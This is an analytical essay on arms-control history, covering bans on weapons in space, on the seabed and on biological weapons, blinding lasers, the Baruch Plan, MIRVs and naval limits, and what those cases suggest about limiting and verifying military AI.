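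The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space. The technology to do so was close, as the United States had exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 km above the Pacific in 1962. But a bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, and missiles on the ground were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control. The treaty allows states to ask to visit each other's bases on the Moon, but it does not require them to open satellites for inspection before launch.

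No state is known to have broken the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, although the Soviet Union got around its wording with warheads designed to come down before completing an orbit. The reports about Russia's Sputnik-S are a harder test of the ban. The satellite would be used to destroy other satellites, which ground-based missiles do less conveniently, rather than to bomb cities. If the reports are right, the ban lasted for nearly sixty years while nuclear weapons in orbit were of little use, and failed when a state found a use for them.

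The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans states from fixing nuclear weapons, or structures for launching them, to the sea floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. At the time, such weapons existed only in studies, and submarines could already hide missiles underwater and move them around. Members may observe each other's seabed activities without interfering, and may take complaints to the UN Security Council. There is no known breach. The treaty allows Russia's Poseidon torpedo as long as a submarine carries it, and Russia could also leave some on the seabed within 12 nautical miles of its own coast.

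A 1977 convention bans hostile changes to the environment whose effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". American aircraft had already used a crude version of such a weapon from 1967 to 1972, when they seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route from North to South Vietnam, hoping that rain would turn it to mud. Nobody could show that the seeding made much difference. The convention also covers artificial earthquakes and steered hurricanes, which were imaginary. A state that suspects a breach can call a committee of experts or go to the Security Council, but no state has ever made a formal complaint. When Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, it had signed but not ratified the convention, and lawyers doubted whether burning oil counted as manipulating a natural process.

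Scharre and Lamberth conclude that bans on extending war into new places have succeeded only when the line was clear and the weapons had little military value there. The three treaties on places fit that description well, so they are weak evidence that their early timing explains their success.

### The secret Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, often treated as an early ban, was early only in the sense that no army relied on germs to win a war. The weapons already existed. Japan had spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War, and the United States had stocks of several agents when President Nixon renounced the weapons in November 1969. His administration thought them militarily useless because they act slowly, they depend on the weather, some could spread to the attacker's own troops, and the United States had nuclear weapons to retaliate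 with.

The Biological Weapons Convention avoids the mistake of the 1899 Hague declaration, which banned only projectiles designed to spread gas. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile any germ or toxin, however it is made, in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. The ban therefore also covers agents invented later. Britain, which had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, thought that nobody could verify one with the methods of the time, and the convention does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

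The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The following year it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making vaccines and medicines. Leading scientists, including the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, had persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would make much better weapons possible and that the country was falling behind the West. Together with military laboratories, Biopreparat grew into the largest biological weapons programme in history. Its tens of thousands of employees worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and bred antibiotic-resistant strains. Ken Alibek, who ran a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and later became Biopreparat's deputy head, said that in wartime the plant could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year.

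Its civilian cover worked because the equipment was civilian. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a bomb, and satellite photographs don't show which.

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program was nearly exposed in April 1979, when a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They repeated this explanation when the United States asked about the outbreak in 1980, and some American scientists found it plausible. The Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the plant. In 1994, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the day of the leak.

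Human sources exposed the violation, which the convention couldn't do. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that was hard to explain innocently, but their hosts denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to stop. He also agreed to further visits, but these ended within a few years without outsiders entering the main military laboratories. The US government still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

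The lack of inspections also harmed members that complied with the treaty. According to Alibek, he and his colleagues assumed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick and that the Americans had carried on in secret. The United States had no convincing way to show that it had stopped, so this false belief helped to justify the Soviet programme.

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Weak checks are common in arms control. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) found that nearly 40 percent of 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 had no oversight.

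### Blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the best case for acting early, because armies and companies wanted the weapon and some were close to buying it. Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction when Sweden and Switzerland first proposed limits in 1986. A few governments that were interested in the weapons blocked the proposal. Between 1989 and 1991, the ICRC brought together laser specialists, eye doctors, psychiatrists and officers to establish what the weapons would do. Opponents of limits argued that a soldier would rather be blinded than killed.

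In the spring of 1995, the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines and advertised injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as one of its major uses. The US Army had the Laser Countermeasure System, a laser mounted on an M16 rifle that was meant to jam optical sights but could also blind a person a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch (1995), which was campaigning against the weapons, put the planned purchase at $80 million. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* mentions ten American programmes and three experimental lasers that went to Somalia in January 1995. Britain had gone further in the early 1980s, when it fitted dazzling lasers to some warships, but it later withdrew them.

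At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, the United States was the only country to oppose a new protocol outright. The campaign then reached Congress, and in July 51 members wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Human Rights Watch, 1995) records that the government approved a contract for fifty prototypes of the rifle-mounted laser on 31 August. The next day, Perry announced that his department would prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support a ban. The army cancelled its system in October, a week before the conference in Vienna adopted the protocol.

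Negotiators spent much of their time on a loophole like one in the gas declaration. The American draft banned lasers "specifically designed" to blind. French delegates took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second function, just as "sole object" had exempted shells that also contained shrapnel. The ICRC asked the negotiators to spell out the meaning, and the final text covers lasers built to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

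The protocol on blinding lasers bans their use and transfer but not their production or possession. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs stay legal even if they blind someone by accident, and so do lasers aimed at optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that the exception for optical equipment can't cover a laser aimed at binoculars, because the beam would leave them intact and blind the person looking through them.

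Even so, the ban has held. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) calls it by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon and knows of no state that has used a permanently blinding laser in war. Norinco appears to have withdrawn its laser from sale.

### The nine agreements compared

| Agreement | Year | Stage of the weapon | Verification | Result |
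|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from balloons | 1899 | Crude early attempts | None | Lapsed; major powers refused to renew it |
| Gas projectiles | 1899 | Idea and early research | None | Failed in 1914–16 |
| Expanding bullets | 1899 | In service | None, but wounds give evidence | Has mostly held between armies |
| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | No weapons based there | Inspection of any station at any time | Has held |
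| Outer Space Treaty (nuclear weapons in orbit) | 1967 | Tested in space, not stationed there | Visits on the Moon only | No known breach; possible one reported in 2026 |
| Seabed Treaty | 1971 | Studies | Observation and complaints | No known breach |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Developed, stockpiled and used | Complaints only | Secret Soviet violation on a huge scale |
| Environmental modification | 1977 | Cloud seeding tried in war | Expert committee and complaints | No formal complaint |
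| Blinding lasers | 1995 | Prototypes, one on sale | None | Has held |

### Why some of them held

Timing did not decide which bans held. The gas ban came before anyone had a usable weapon but was among the weakest, while the ban on expanding bullets, which were already in use, was among the strongest. Strict verification doesn't explain the difference either. Inspections may have helped in Antarctica, but the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers did well without any.

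Military value explains more. The Biological Weapons Convention comes close to a natural experiment, because two rivals signed the same text on the same day. The United States thought biological weapons were nearly useless and appears to have complied, while the Soviet Union thought they had great potential and cheated. The two governments also differed in other ways, including that a secret programme was easier to hide from Soviet newspapers than from American ones. But the pattern recurs with gas, which every major army used once it seemed to work, and perhaps with nuclear weapons in orbit.

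A banned weapon is less valuable when a substitute exists. Submarines made seabed missiles unnecessary, as ordinary missiles did bombs in orbit. Crootof notes that American forces in Iraq used lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which often serves the same purpose as blinding them. In April 1915 the German army had no comparable alternative to poison gas for breaking through a trench line.

The role of stigma is harder to judge, because people may come to abhor a weapon only after giving it up. The ban on blinding lasers is difficult to explain without stigma. A critic on Just Security finds it absurd that international law lets a soldier kill an enemy with a laser but not blind him. The ICRC overcame such objections partly with a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. But an ancient taboo against poison didn't prevent gas warfare, and revulsion at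 germ weapons may have encouraged the Soviet Union to hide its programme rather than end it.

Early timing still seems to have helped with lasers. The US Army had admitted it hadn't settled its tactics for the weapon, and the defence department could cancel the programme with only the loss of a small contract and some embarrassment. If thousands of soldiers had already trained with it, Perry would have had a harder time. Timing may therefore be decisive when a weapon is useful but replaceable, but make little difference when states badly want it.

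### The selection problem

Even if every early ban had held, that wouldn't prove that early bans work, because states choose what to ban. If they mostly sign early treaties about weapons they don't want, those treaties will hold whether or not signing early helps.

Early bans could hold far more often than late ones even if timing had no effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 50 low-value weapons and 50 high-value ones, and that bans on low-value weapons hold 90 percent of the time and bans on high-value weapons 40 percent. Early on, states ban 40 low-value weapons and 5 high-value ones. Of these 45 bans, 36 + 2 = 38 hold, or 84 percent. Later, perhaps after seeing the damage high-value weapons do, states ban 20 of them and the other 10 low-value weapons. Of these 30 bans, 8 + 9 = 17 hold, or 57 percent.

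In this example, states sign an early ban on one valuable weapon in ten, and 40 percent of those bans hold. A state that wanted to ban a valuable weapon early would therefore have a 4 percent chance of getting a ban that lasts, not 84 percent.

The best way to reduce the problem is to look only at cases in which a capable state wanted the weapon. Britain wanted expanding bullets, several powers came to want gas and bombers, the Soviet Union wanted germ weapons, and the US Army wanted its lasers. Two of these five bans have held, and the other three failed, at least for the states that wanted the weapons. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, and someone could reasonably count them differently, but they don't support confidence in early bans on weapons that states value.

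The selection problem also weakens the case against early bans. Governments rarely try to ban valuable weapons early, so such bans have had few chances to succeed. Some weapons may also look worthless today because treaties kept anyone from developing them. For example, nobody knows how useful blinding lasers would have become with thirty years of work.

### Which cases resemble military AI

Autonomous weapons most resemble poison gas. In both cases, a large civilian industry supplies the technology, its military value became clear only in war, and the obvious ways to define a ban leave loopholes. A ban on targeting people could miss weapons like the Zaporizhzhia drone, much as the 1899 ban missed gas shells that also contained shrapnel.

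In *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), Human Rights Watch offered the ban on blinding lasers as the better model for a ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that both weapons trouble the public conscience and could spread cheaply to armed groups and repressive governments. The ICRC's experts had predicted that rich countries would be the only ones with blinding lasers for 20 or 30 years at most, which helped persuade those countries' armed forces that they would be safer if nobody had them. Human Rights Watch accepts that autonomous weapons could change war far more than lasers would have, but thinks this makes a ban more urgent.

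It may well make a ban more urgent, but Crootof is right that it also makes one less likely. She compared the two weapons on a dozen features of past bans and found that only one, public campaigning, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons can do things that no other weapon can, armies already had some of them, and violations would be hard to detect. Whether a ban would still come before the weapons were in service depends on how they are defined. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) counts missiles that home in on radars, automatic defences against incoming fire and many loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. Some of these have been in service for decades.

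Wan and colleagues point out that biological weapons and military AI also both rely on civilian equipment, and that a model built for logistics can be turned to targeting. They fear that governments will sign an agreement on military AI, report on themselves voluntarily and never check each other. A secret programme to develop AI software would be easier to hide than Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, because it would need fewer buildings and no fermenters. Training the largest models is a partial exception, since for now it requires data centres that outsiders can see.

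A rule requiring humans to make nuclear launch decisions resembles the treaties banning nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed, because most nuclear powers have little to gain from automatic launch and can rely on trained officers instead. Perimeter, the Soviet system built to ensure retaliation if the leadership was killed, suggests that a government afraid of losing its leaders may see more value in automation.

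No treaty in the table covered anything that governments valued as highly as some now value superintelligence. The nearest comparison is with germ weapons, which could also harm the state that released them. That danger helped convince US officials that the weapons weren't worth having, but Soviet officials who knew of it saw a chance to get ahead.

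## Limits that came late or were refused

Governments valued the atomic bomb highly. In 1946 the United States, the only country that had it, offered to put it under international control, but no agreement followed. A generation later the superpowers failed to stop missiles with multiple warheads. By contrast, a 1922 treaty limited battleships for almost fifteen years, even though the major navies already had dozens of them when it was signed.

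### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led its technical advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They faced the problem, described in *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), that uranium for a power station goes through the same early processes as uranium for a bomb, so an inspector who finds a plant can't easily tell what it is for.

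The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published that March, proposed relying mainly on ownership instead of inspection. An international authority would own the world's uranium and run the plants that could make bomb material, leaving only safer work to governments and companies. A government that ran its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for. The advisers expected that a country which seized the authority's plants would need about a year to build enough bombs to be a serious threat. That would give other countries time to respond, probably by going to war.

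President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to a new United Nations commission. Baruch made two important changes to it. Mining companies had lobbied him against international ownership, so he offered looser control over mines. He also wanted swift punishment for violators, with no right for the great powers to veto it in the Security Council. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues all opposed the penalties as unworkable. The demand to abolish the veto gave Moscow a principle to object to, and it would not have made the penalties easier to enforce, because the final penalty was war and a war against the Soviet Union would have been just as hard to fight.

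The order of the steps was a deeper problem. Under Baruch's plan, the authority would first survey the world's uranium and then take over dangerous activities in stages. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls worked, and it set no date for doing so. Vannevar Bush, a scientist on Acheson's committee, argued that the United States had sent most of its troops home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies.

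Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards. He rejected international ownership and far-reaching inspection as interference in a country's internal affairs. Soviet negotiators later accepted periodic visits to declared plants, but offered almost no way to detect secret ones.

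Whichever step came first, one side had to take the first risk. Suppose each side would gain 10 from a finished agreement, and the side that moved first would lose 30 if the other then stopped. It should go first only if it thinks the chance that the other will continue is above 30/40, or 75 percent. If the first step put only 3 at risk, a chance above 3/13, or about 23 percent, would be enough. Small steps were hard to find in 1946 because neither side could take back information once it was shared, whether that was what foreign surveyors had seen in the Soviet Union or the design of an American bomb.

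On 31 December 1946 the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and the talks dragged on until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet nuclear test.

Historians disagree about how much was lost. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. The two governments had distrusted each other since early 1945, their interests clashed around the world, and by mid-1946 Washington had given up whatever hope it had. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, doubts that any American offer would have stopped Stalin from wanting his own bomb. Wu puts more weight on American diplomacy, which relied too heavily on a technical design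 and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded that neither country would take the risks the other required.

A more conciliatory negotiator could have dropped the dispute over the veto and offered a date for ending bomb production. This might have exposed Soviet intentions sooner, but it probably would not have produced a treaty, because Stalin already had a bomb programme and had sped it up after Hiroshima. The plan came after the United States had built the bomb but before the Soviet Union had. Any limit that took effect at once would have either made the American advantage permanent, which was unacceptable to the Soviet government, or removed it, which was unacceptable to the American government.

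### Why multiple warheads favour striking first

By the late 1960s both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals, and the next dispute was over multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads that share one missile but can each hit a different target.

Suppose two countries each have ten missiles in ten silos, and a warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile carries one warhead, a country that fires all ten can expect to destroy eight enemy missiles, leaving it with none and its enemy with two.

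If every missile now carries ten warheads, the attacker can aim two at each silo, which raises the chance of destroying it to 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent. Attacking all ten silos takes 20 warheads, or two missiles. The attacker still has eight missiles with 80 warheads, while the victim can expect to have less than one missile left. The attacker's ten missiles, which occupy only ten silos, could attack 50 silos in this way.

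Even this attack would be risky, since there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one missile survives with its ten warheads. But waiting is dangerous too, because the other side can make the same calculation. In a crisis, each side has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles. The danger comes from putting many warheads on a missile in a silo that the enemy can find. MIRVs on a hidden submarine don't give the enemy the same reason to strike first.

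### The ban that Washington avoided

The United States began its MIRV programme in 1965. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) gives two reasons: the Soviet Union was developing a missile defence around Moscow, which extra warheads could overwhelm, and MIRVs were a cheap way to add warheads without building more missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, opposed the programme because he expected the Soviet Union to copy it.

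The first American MIRV test took place on 16 August 1968. Talks on limiting strategic weapons were about to start, but Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia a few days later, which delayed the talks until November 1969. The delay mattered because a ban was easiest to check before testing finished. Satellites and radars could detect test flights, but once a missile was in its silo, nobody outside could see how many warheads it carried. By June 1969 the United States had carried out seven MIRV flight tests on its Minuteman missiles and had scheduled 21 more for the following twelve months.

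Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted both countries to "stop where we are". Under his proposal, they would have built no more missile launchers, deployed no MIRVs and frozen their missile defences. The Soviet Union would have given up its rapid missile build-up, and the United States its lead in MIRVs. President Nixon forbade Smith to present the idea, so nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have agreed.

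Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, hoped that better technology would restore the superiority the United States had in the early 1960s, but they faced strong pressure for a ban. The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging a halt to new strategic weapons. In March 1970 Ronald Spiers, a State Department official, wrote in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* that a MIRV ban and very low levels of missile defence would serve American security best.

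According to Kieninger, the White House answered this pressure with an offer that it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but not on producing them, and demanded inspections on Soviet soil. The United States had nearly finished its tests, so it could have kept producing proven warheads, while the Soviet Union, which had tested none, would have been barred from testing any. Moscow proposed a ban on production and deployment that required no inspections and still allowed testing, so that it could catch up. American MIRVs entered service that summer.

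### The agreements of 1972

In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads.

Missile defences were easier to limit because neither country had a good system. They were also expensive and needed huge radars that satellites could see. In 1970 the Soviet delegation quickly accepted an American proposal to defend only the two capitals. The US Senate had come within one vote of stopping the American system in August 1969. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), apparently a set of US briefing notes, concedes that Congress would never have paid for the full version. It also lists as an advantage that the launcher agreement did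 not limit American MIRVs.

Limiting missile defences removed the main official reason for having MIRVs, but by then the United States also relied on them to offset the Soviet Union's lead in missiles. The Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based missiles against 1,054 American ones. Nixon's aides defended this gap by arguing that the United States would have more warheads, about 5,900 to the Soviet Union's 3,700. That argument would no longer hold once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. Smith had warned in 1969 that by leaving some weapons out of an agreement, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

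The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Its missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry more. The Pentagon's official history, *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, judges that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed the best American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. The researcher Pavel Podvig later found in Soviet records that the missiles were less accurate than American officials had feared. The fear nonetheless helped turn American opinion against further agreements.

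In May 1973 Kissinger proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own. He privately called the American position so cynical that it embarrassed him, and Brezhnev refused. At Vladivostok in November 1974 the two sides agreed that each could have up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, a limit high enough to allow thousands of new warheads.

A few days later Kissinger told reporters that he wished he "had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" in 1969 and 1970. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) considers this the closest he came to regretting his record as a negotiator. A later article on the same site, Arms Control Wonk (2016), replies that he and the other main participants had known the consequences perfectly well. Kieninger found a memorandum that supports this reply. In it, Kissinger's staff told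 him in June 1969 that 400 large Soviet missiles could one day carry 3,200 accurate warheads, about three for every American silo.

The decision to put multiple warheads on land-based missiles took far longer to reverse than to make. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which would have banned them, but the treaty never entered into force.

### Battleships that anyone could count

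The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best case for a late bargain. After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning or building battleships they could barely afford. Japan's navy took nearly a third of the national budget in 1921. Scharre and Lamberth say the wish to avoid a costly race was a main reason for signing.

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference in November 1921 with an offer to scrap 30 large warships. Fifteen of them were still under construction and had already cost more than $330 million. Most of the spending in the battleship race was still to come, because each new class made the last one obsolete and a navy that finished its ships would soon have had to build newer ones. An agreement could therefore still save a lot of money, unlike in the earlier example of a race with even odds, where past spending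 made agreement less attractive because it left less to save.

The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With few exceptions, the five countries agreed not to start new ones for ten years. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés and journalists could watch, and a navy couldn't hide one at sea for long.

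Japan's share was 60 percent of the American one. Its naval planners had wanted 70, because they thought an American fleet would need to be at least 50 percent stronger to win after crossing the Pacific. The American fleet would be 43 percent stronger than Japan's at 70 percent, and 67 percent stronger at 60. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew it would accept the lower figure. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made an attack on Japan harder. Each of the three main powers could still defend its own waters.

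Competition moved to the types of ship whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to eight inches, but a country could build as many as it wanted. Navies that had owned few ships of that size treated the maximum as the standard, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers secretly exceeded it. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on limits to the number of cruisers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but many Japanese officers resented Japan's smaller share, and in December 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty system. The limits on fleet size lapsed at the end of 1936.

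The treaty therefore saved a lot of money and postponed a race without removing its causes. A ban on very large AI training runs could similarly give companies and armed forces more reason to assign their best people to better algorithms, or to many smaller military systems that the ban didn't cover.

### Waiting for parity or a crisis

The Soviet record supports the view some people hold that rivals can agree only once they are roughly equal. Moscow rejected an American proposal to freeze strategic forces in 1964, when it was far behind. Kieninger writes that Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only after they had caught up. In 1973 they also refused a limit that would have denied them MIRVs, but they accepted an equal limit a year later. Late negotiators also know more about the weapons. In 1922 admirals knew what a battleship cost and could do, whereas the delegates at The Hague in 1899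 had to guess about aircraft.

But equality was not enough in 1969, when the superpowers were close to parity in missiles and still let MIRVs go ahead. It was not strictly necessary in 1922 either, when Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for safer waters. In the successful bargains, each side could give up something the other wanted stopped. Smith's proposal also met this condition, although the two countries were ahead in different things. The Baruch Plan did not, because the Soviet Union had no bombs to trade and didn't want to trade its secrecy.

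Another view is that governments need a scare before they will accept limits. Test-ban talks had long been stuck, but within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed a ban on most nuclear tests. An undated paper from the Hoover Institution compares today's AI competition with that period and argues for moving quickly to a US-Chinese détente based on AI arms control.

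A crisis can also end in the war the limits were meant to prevent. Suppose each crisis has a 30 percent chance of producing an agreement, a 10 percent chance of causing a war, and otherwise changes nothing. If the rivals wait, the chance that war comes first is 10/(10 + 30), or 25 percent. People remember the Cuban crisis as a useful lesson partly because they survived it. It makes more sense to draft an agreement beforehand than to count on a crisis to produce one. Leaders then have something to sign if a crisis makes them willing.

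AI also makes parity harder to recognise. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, so a smaller arsenal can still count as parity. They see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. A government that is two months behind in AI may therefore feel no safer than one that is seven months behind. There has also been no demonstration of AI's danger as clear as Hiroshima was for nuclear weapons.

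The history of MIRVs suggests that it is risky to wait for China to draw level with the United States before limiting military AI. The two countries might become more equal while the systems they needed to limit became harder to see. An agreement could instead address the inequality by setting a common ceiling rather than a freeze. If the leader's largest permitted system were at level 10 and the follower's at 7, a ceiling of 12 would let the follower catch up, whereas a freeze would keep it behind. The ceiling would also let both countries advance beyond their current levels, as the limit of 1,320 missiles did. That may be tolerable for drones or targeting software, but it would defeat the purpose if nobody could control a system at level 11.

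Small, reversible steps are another way to start before parity. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests reviving graduated reciprocation, a Cold War idea in which rivals reduce tension by answering each other's restraint with their own. This could avoid the trap of 1946, provided that the side that moves first loses little if the other doesn't respond. The approach would suit limits on how armed forces use AI better than a halt to the most advanced research, because a country could lose most of its lead in a single unanswered pause.

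A late bargain over ordinary military AI remains possible, because a country that falls behind in drones can still build more and negotiate later. That might not be true of superintelligence. If the dominance doctrine is right, the winner would have no reason to bargain and the loser would have nothing to offer. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, the two could negotiate late, as the superpowers did, but superintelligence would already have been built.

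## Can limits on AI be verified?

Rivals that agree to limit AI will want to check on each other's compliance. How sure they need to be is partly a political question, as the United States and the Soviet Union found in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant instruments could detect an underground explosion but couldn't always tell it from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, but the United States wanted seven.

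*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that neither number came from a seismologist. As an invented example, suppose the Soviet Union had 50 unexplained tremors a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have about a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have about a 55 percent chance. Science can't settle whether 55 percent is enough, and each extra visit would also give foreign inspectors another chance to spy.

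Each side of the American debate used the technical uncertainty to support its case. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and opponents of the ban assumed this would be easy. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed and how much a cheat would lose if caught. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty the two governments signed that summer left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

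### What inspectors learn along the way

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the fear of spying is a real obstacle to inspections. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they put its security at risk. Often no level of access meets both conditions. An inspector who counts the tanks in a depot also learns where the depot is and how well its owner guards it. Similarly, a list of data centres for inspectors would also identify targets for the sabotage that MAIM's supporters expect.

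Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 15 if inspectors caught it. If inspectors catch cheating with probability d, cheating is worth 10(1 − d) − 15d on average, which is negative when d is above 40 percent. The treaty is worth 5 to a state that keeps it, but every ten percentage points of detection expose secrets worth 1. The state will therefore accept inspections with up to a 50 percent chance of catching cheating, and the two sides can agree on any detection rate between 40 and 50 percent. If the same inspections exposed secrets worth 2, the state would accept no more than 25 percent, which is too low to deter cheating, so there would be no treaty even though both sides wanted one.

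The superpowers found a way to verify limits on some missiles. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an online essay, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. X-raying containers at the gate let inspectors check for banned missiles without going near the production line. AI has no obvious equivalent checkpoint.

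### The "dead zone"

In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why limits on AI are hard to verify. They consider whether outsiders can tell a technology's military form from its civilian one, and how deeply it is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. A missile silo is easy to identify and separate from ordinary industry. AI is at the other extreme, in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. People can use the same model to plan deliveries or air strikes, so an inspector would have to examine its code, its training data and how people use it. That would expose both commercial secrets and military weaknesses.

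They therefore reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. A visit to a leading AI company could reveal a great deal about a country's army and the rest of its economy, while a visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about either.

Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship needs crew quarters, which help to identify it. A cargo ship that steers itself could carry missile launchers and still look like a cargo ship.

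Their argument is strongest for finished software and weaker for the training of the largest models. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention learned that they could not tell from a fermenter whether it was making vaccines or germ weapons, but thousands of advanced chips in one place at least show that somebody is doing a lot of computing. Daley puts such data centres between missile silos and biotechnology for ease of verification. They are easy to see, but a single one may serve researchers, paying customers and intelligence agencies.

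### A cartel to keep military AI recognisable

Vaynman and Volpe want governments to make military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles stood on similar launch pads. By the 1970s, the armed forces had moved their missiles into hardened silos so they could survive an attack, while the space agencies kept launching large liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground. These choices made missiles much easier to count, although helping inspectors was not the aim.

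Vaynman and Volpe propose an AI "cartel" of the leading states and companies. Members would run military AI on distinctive hardware, develop it on isolated networks and mark it with a cryptographic signature. They would require military systems to produce explanations that people could follow, and would audit each other. Countries outside the group would have to accept the same rules before buying military AI from a member.

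Companies might join because governments are large customers and because staying out could cost them more than joining. American chemical firms could have lost $600 million a year if they were left outside the markets covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could also provide customs checks and detection tools that no company could afford alone.

The plan is weak because a signature identifies only systems whose owners want them recognised. A state that meant to cheat would use an unmarked civilian model. The US armed forces already use a commercial model, Claude, within Maven, so separating military from civilian models would mean giving up some of the best software on the market or paying for a separate military version. Also, no one can yet make a large language model give a complete and reliable account of its own reasoning.

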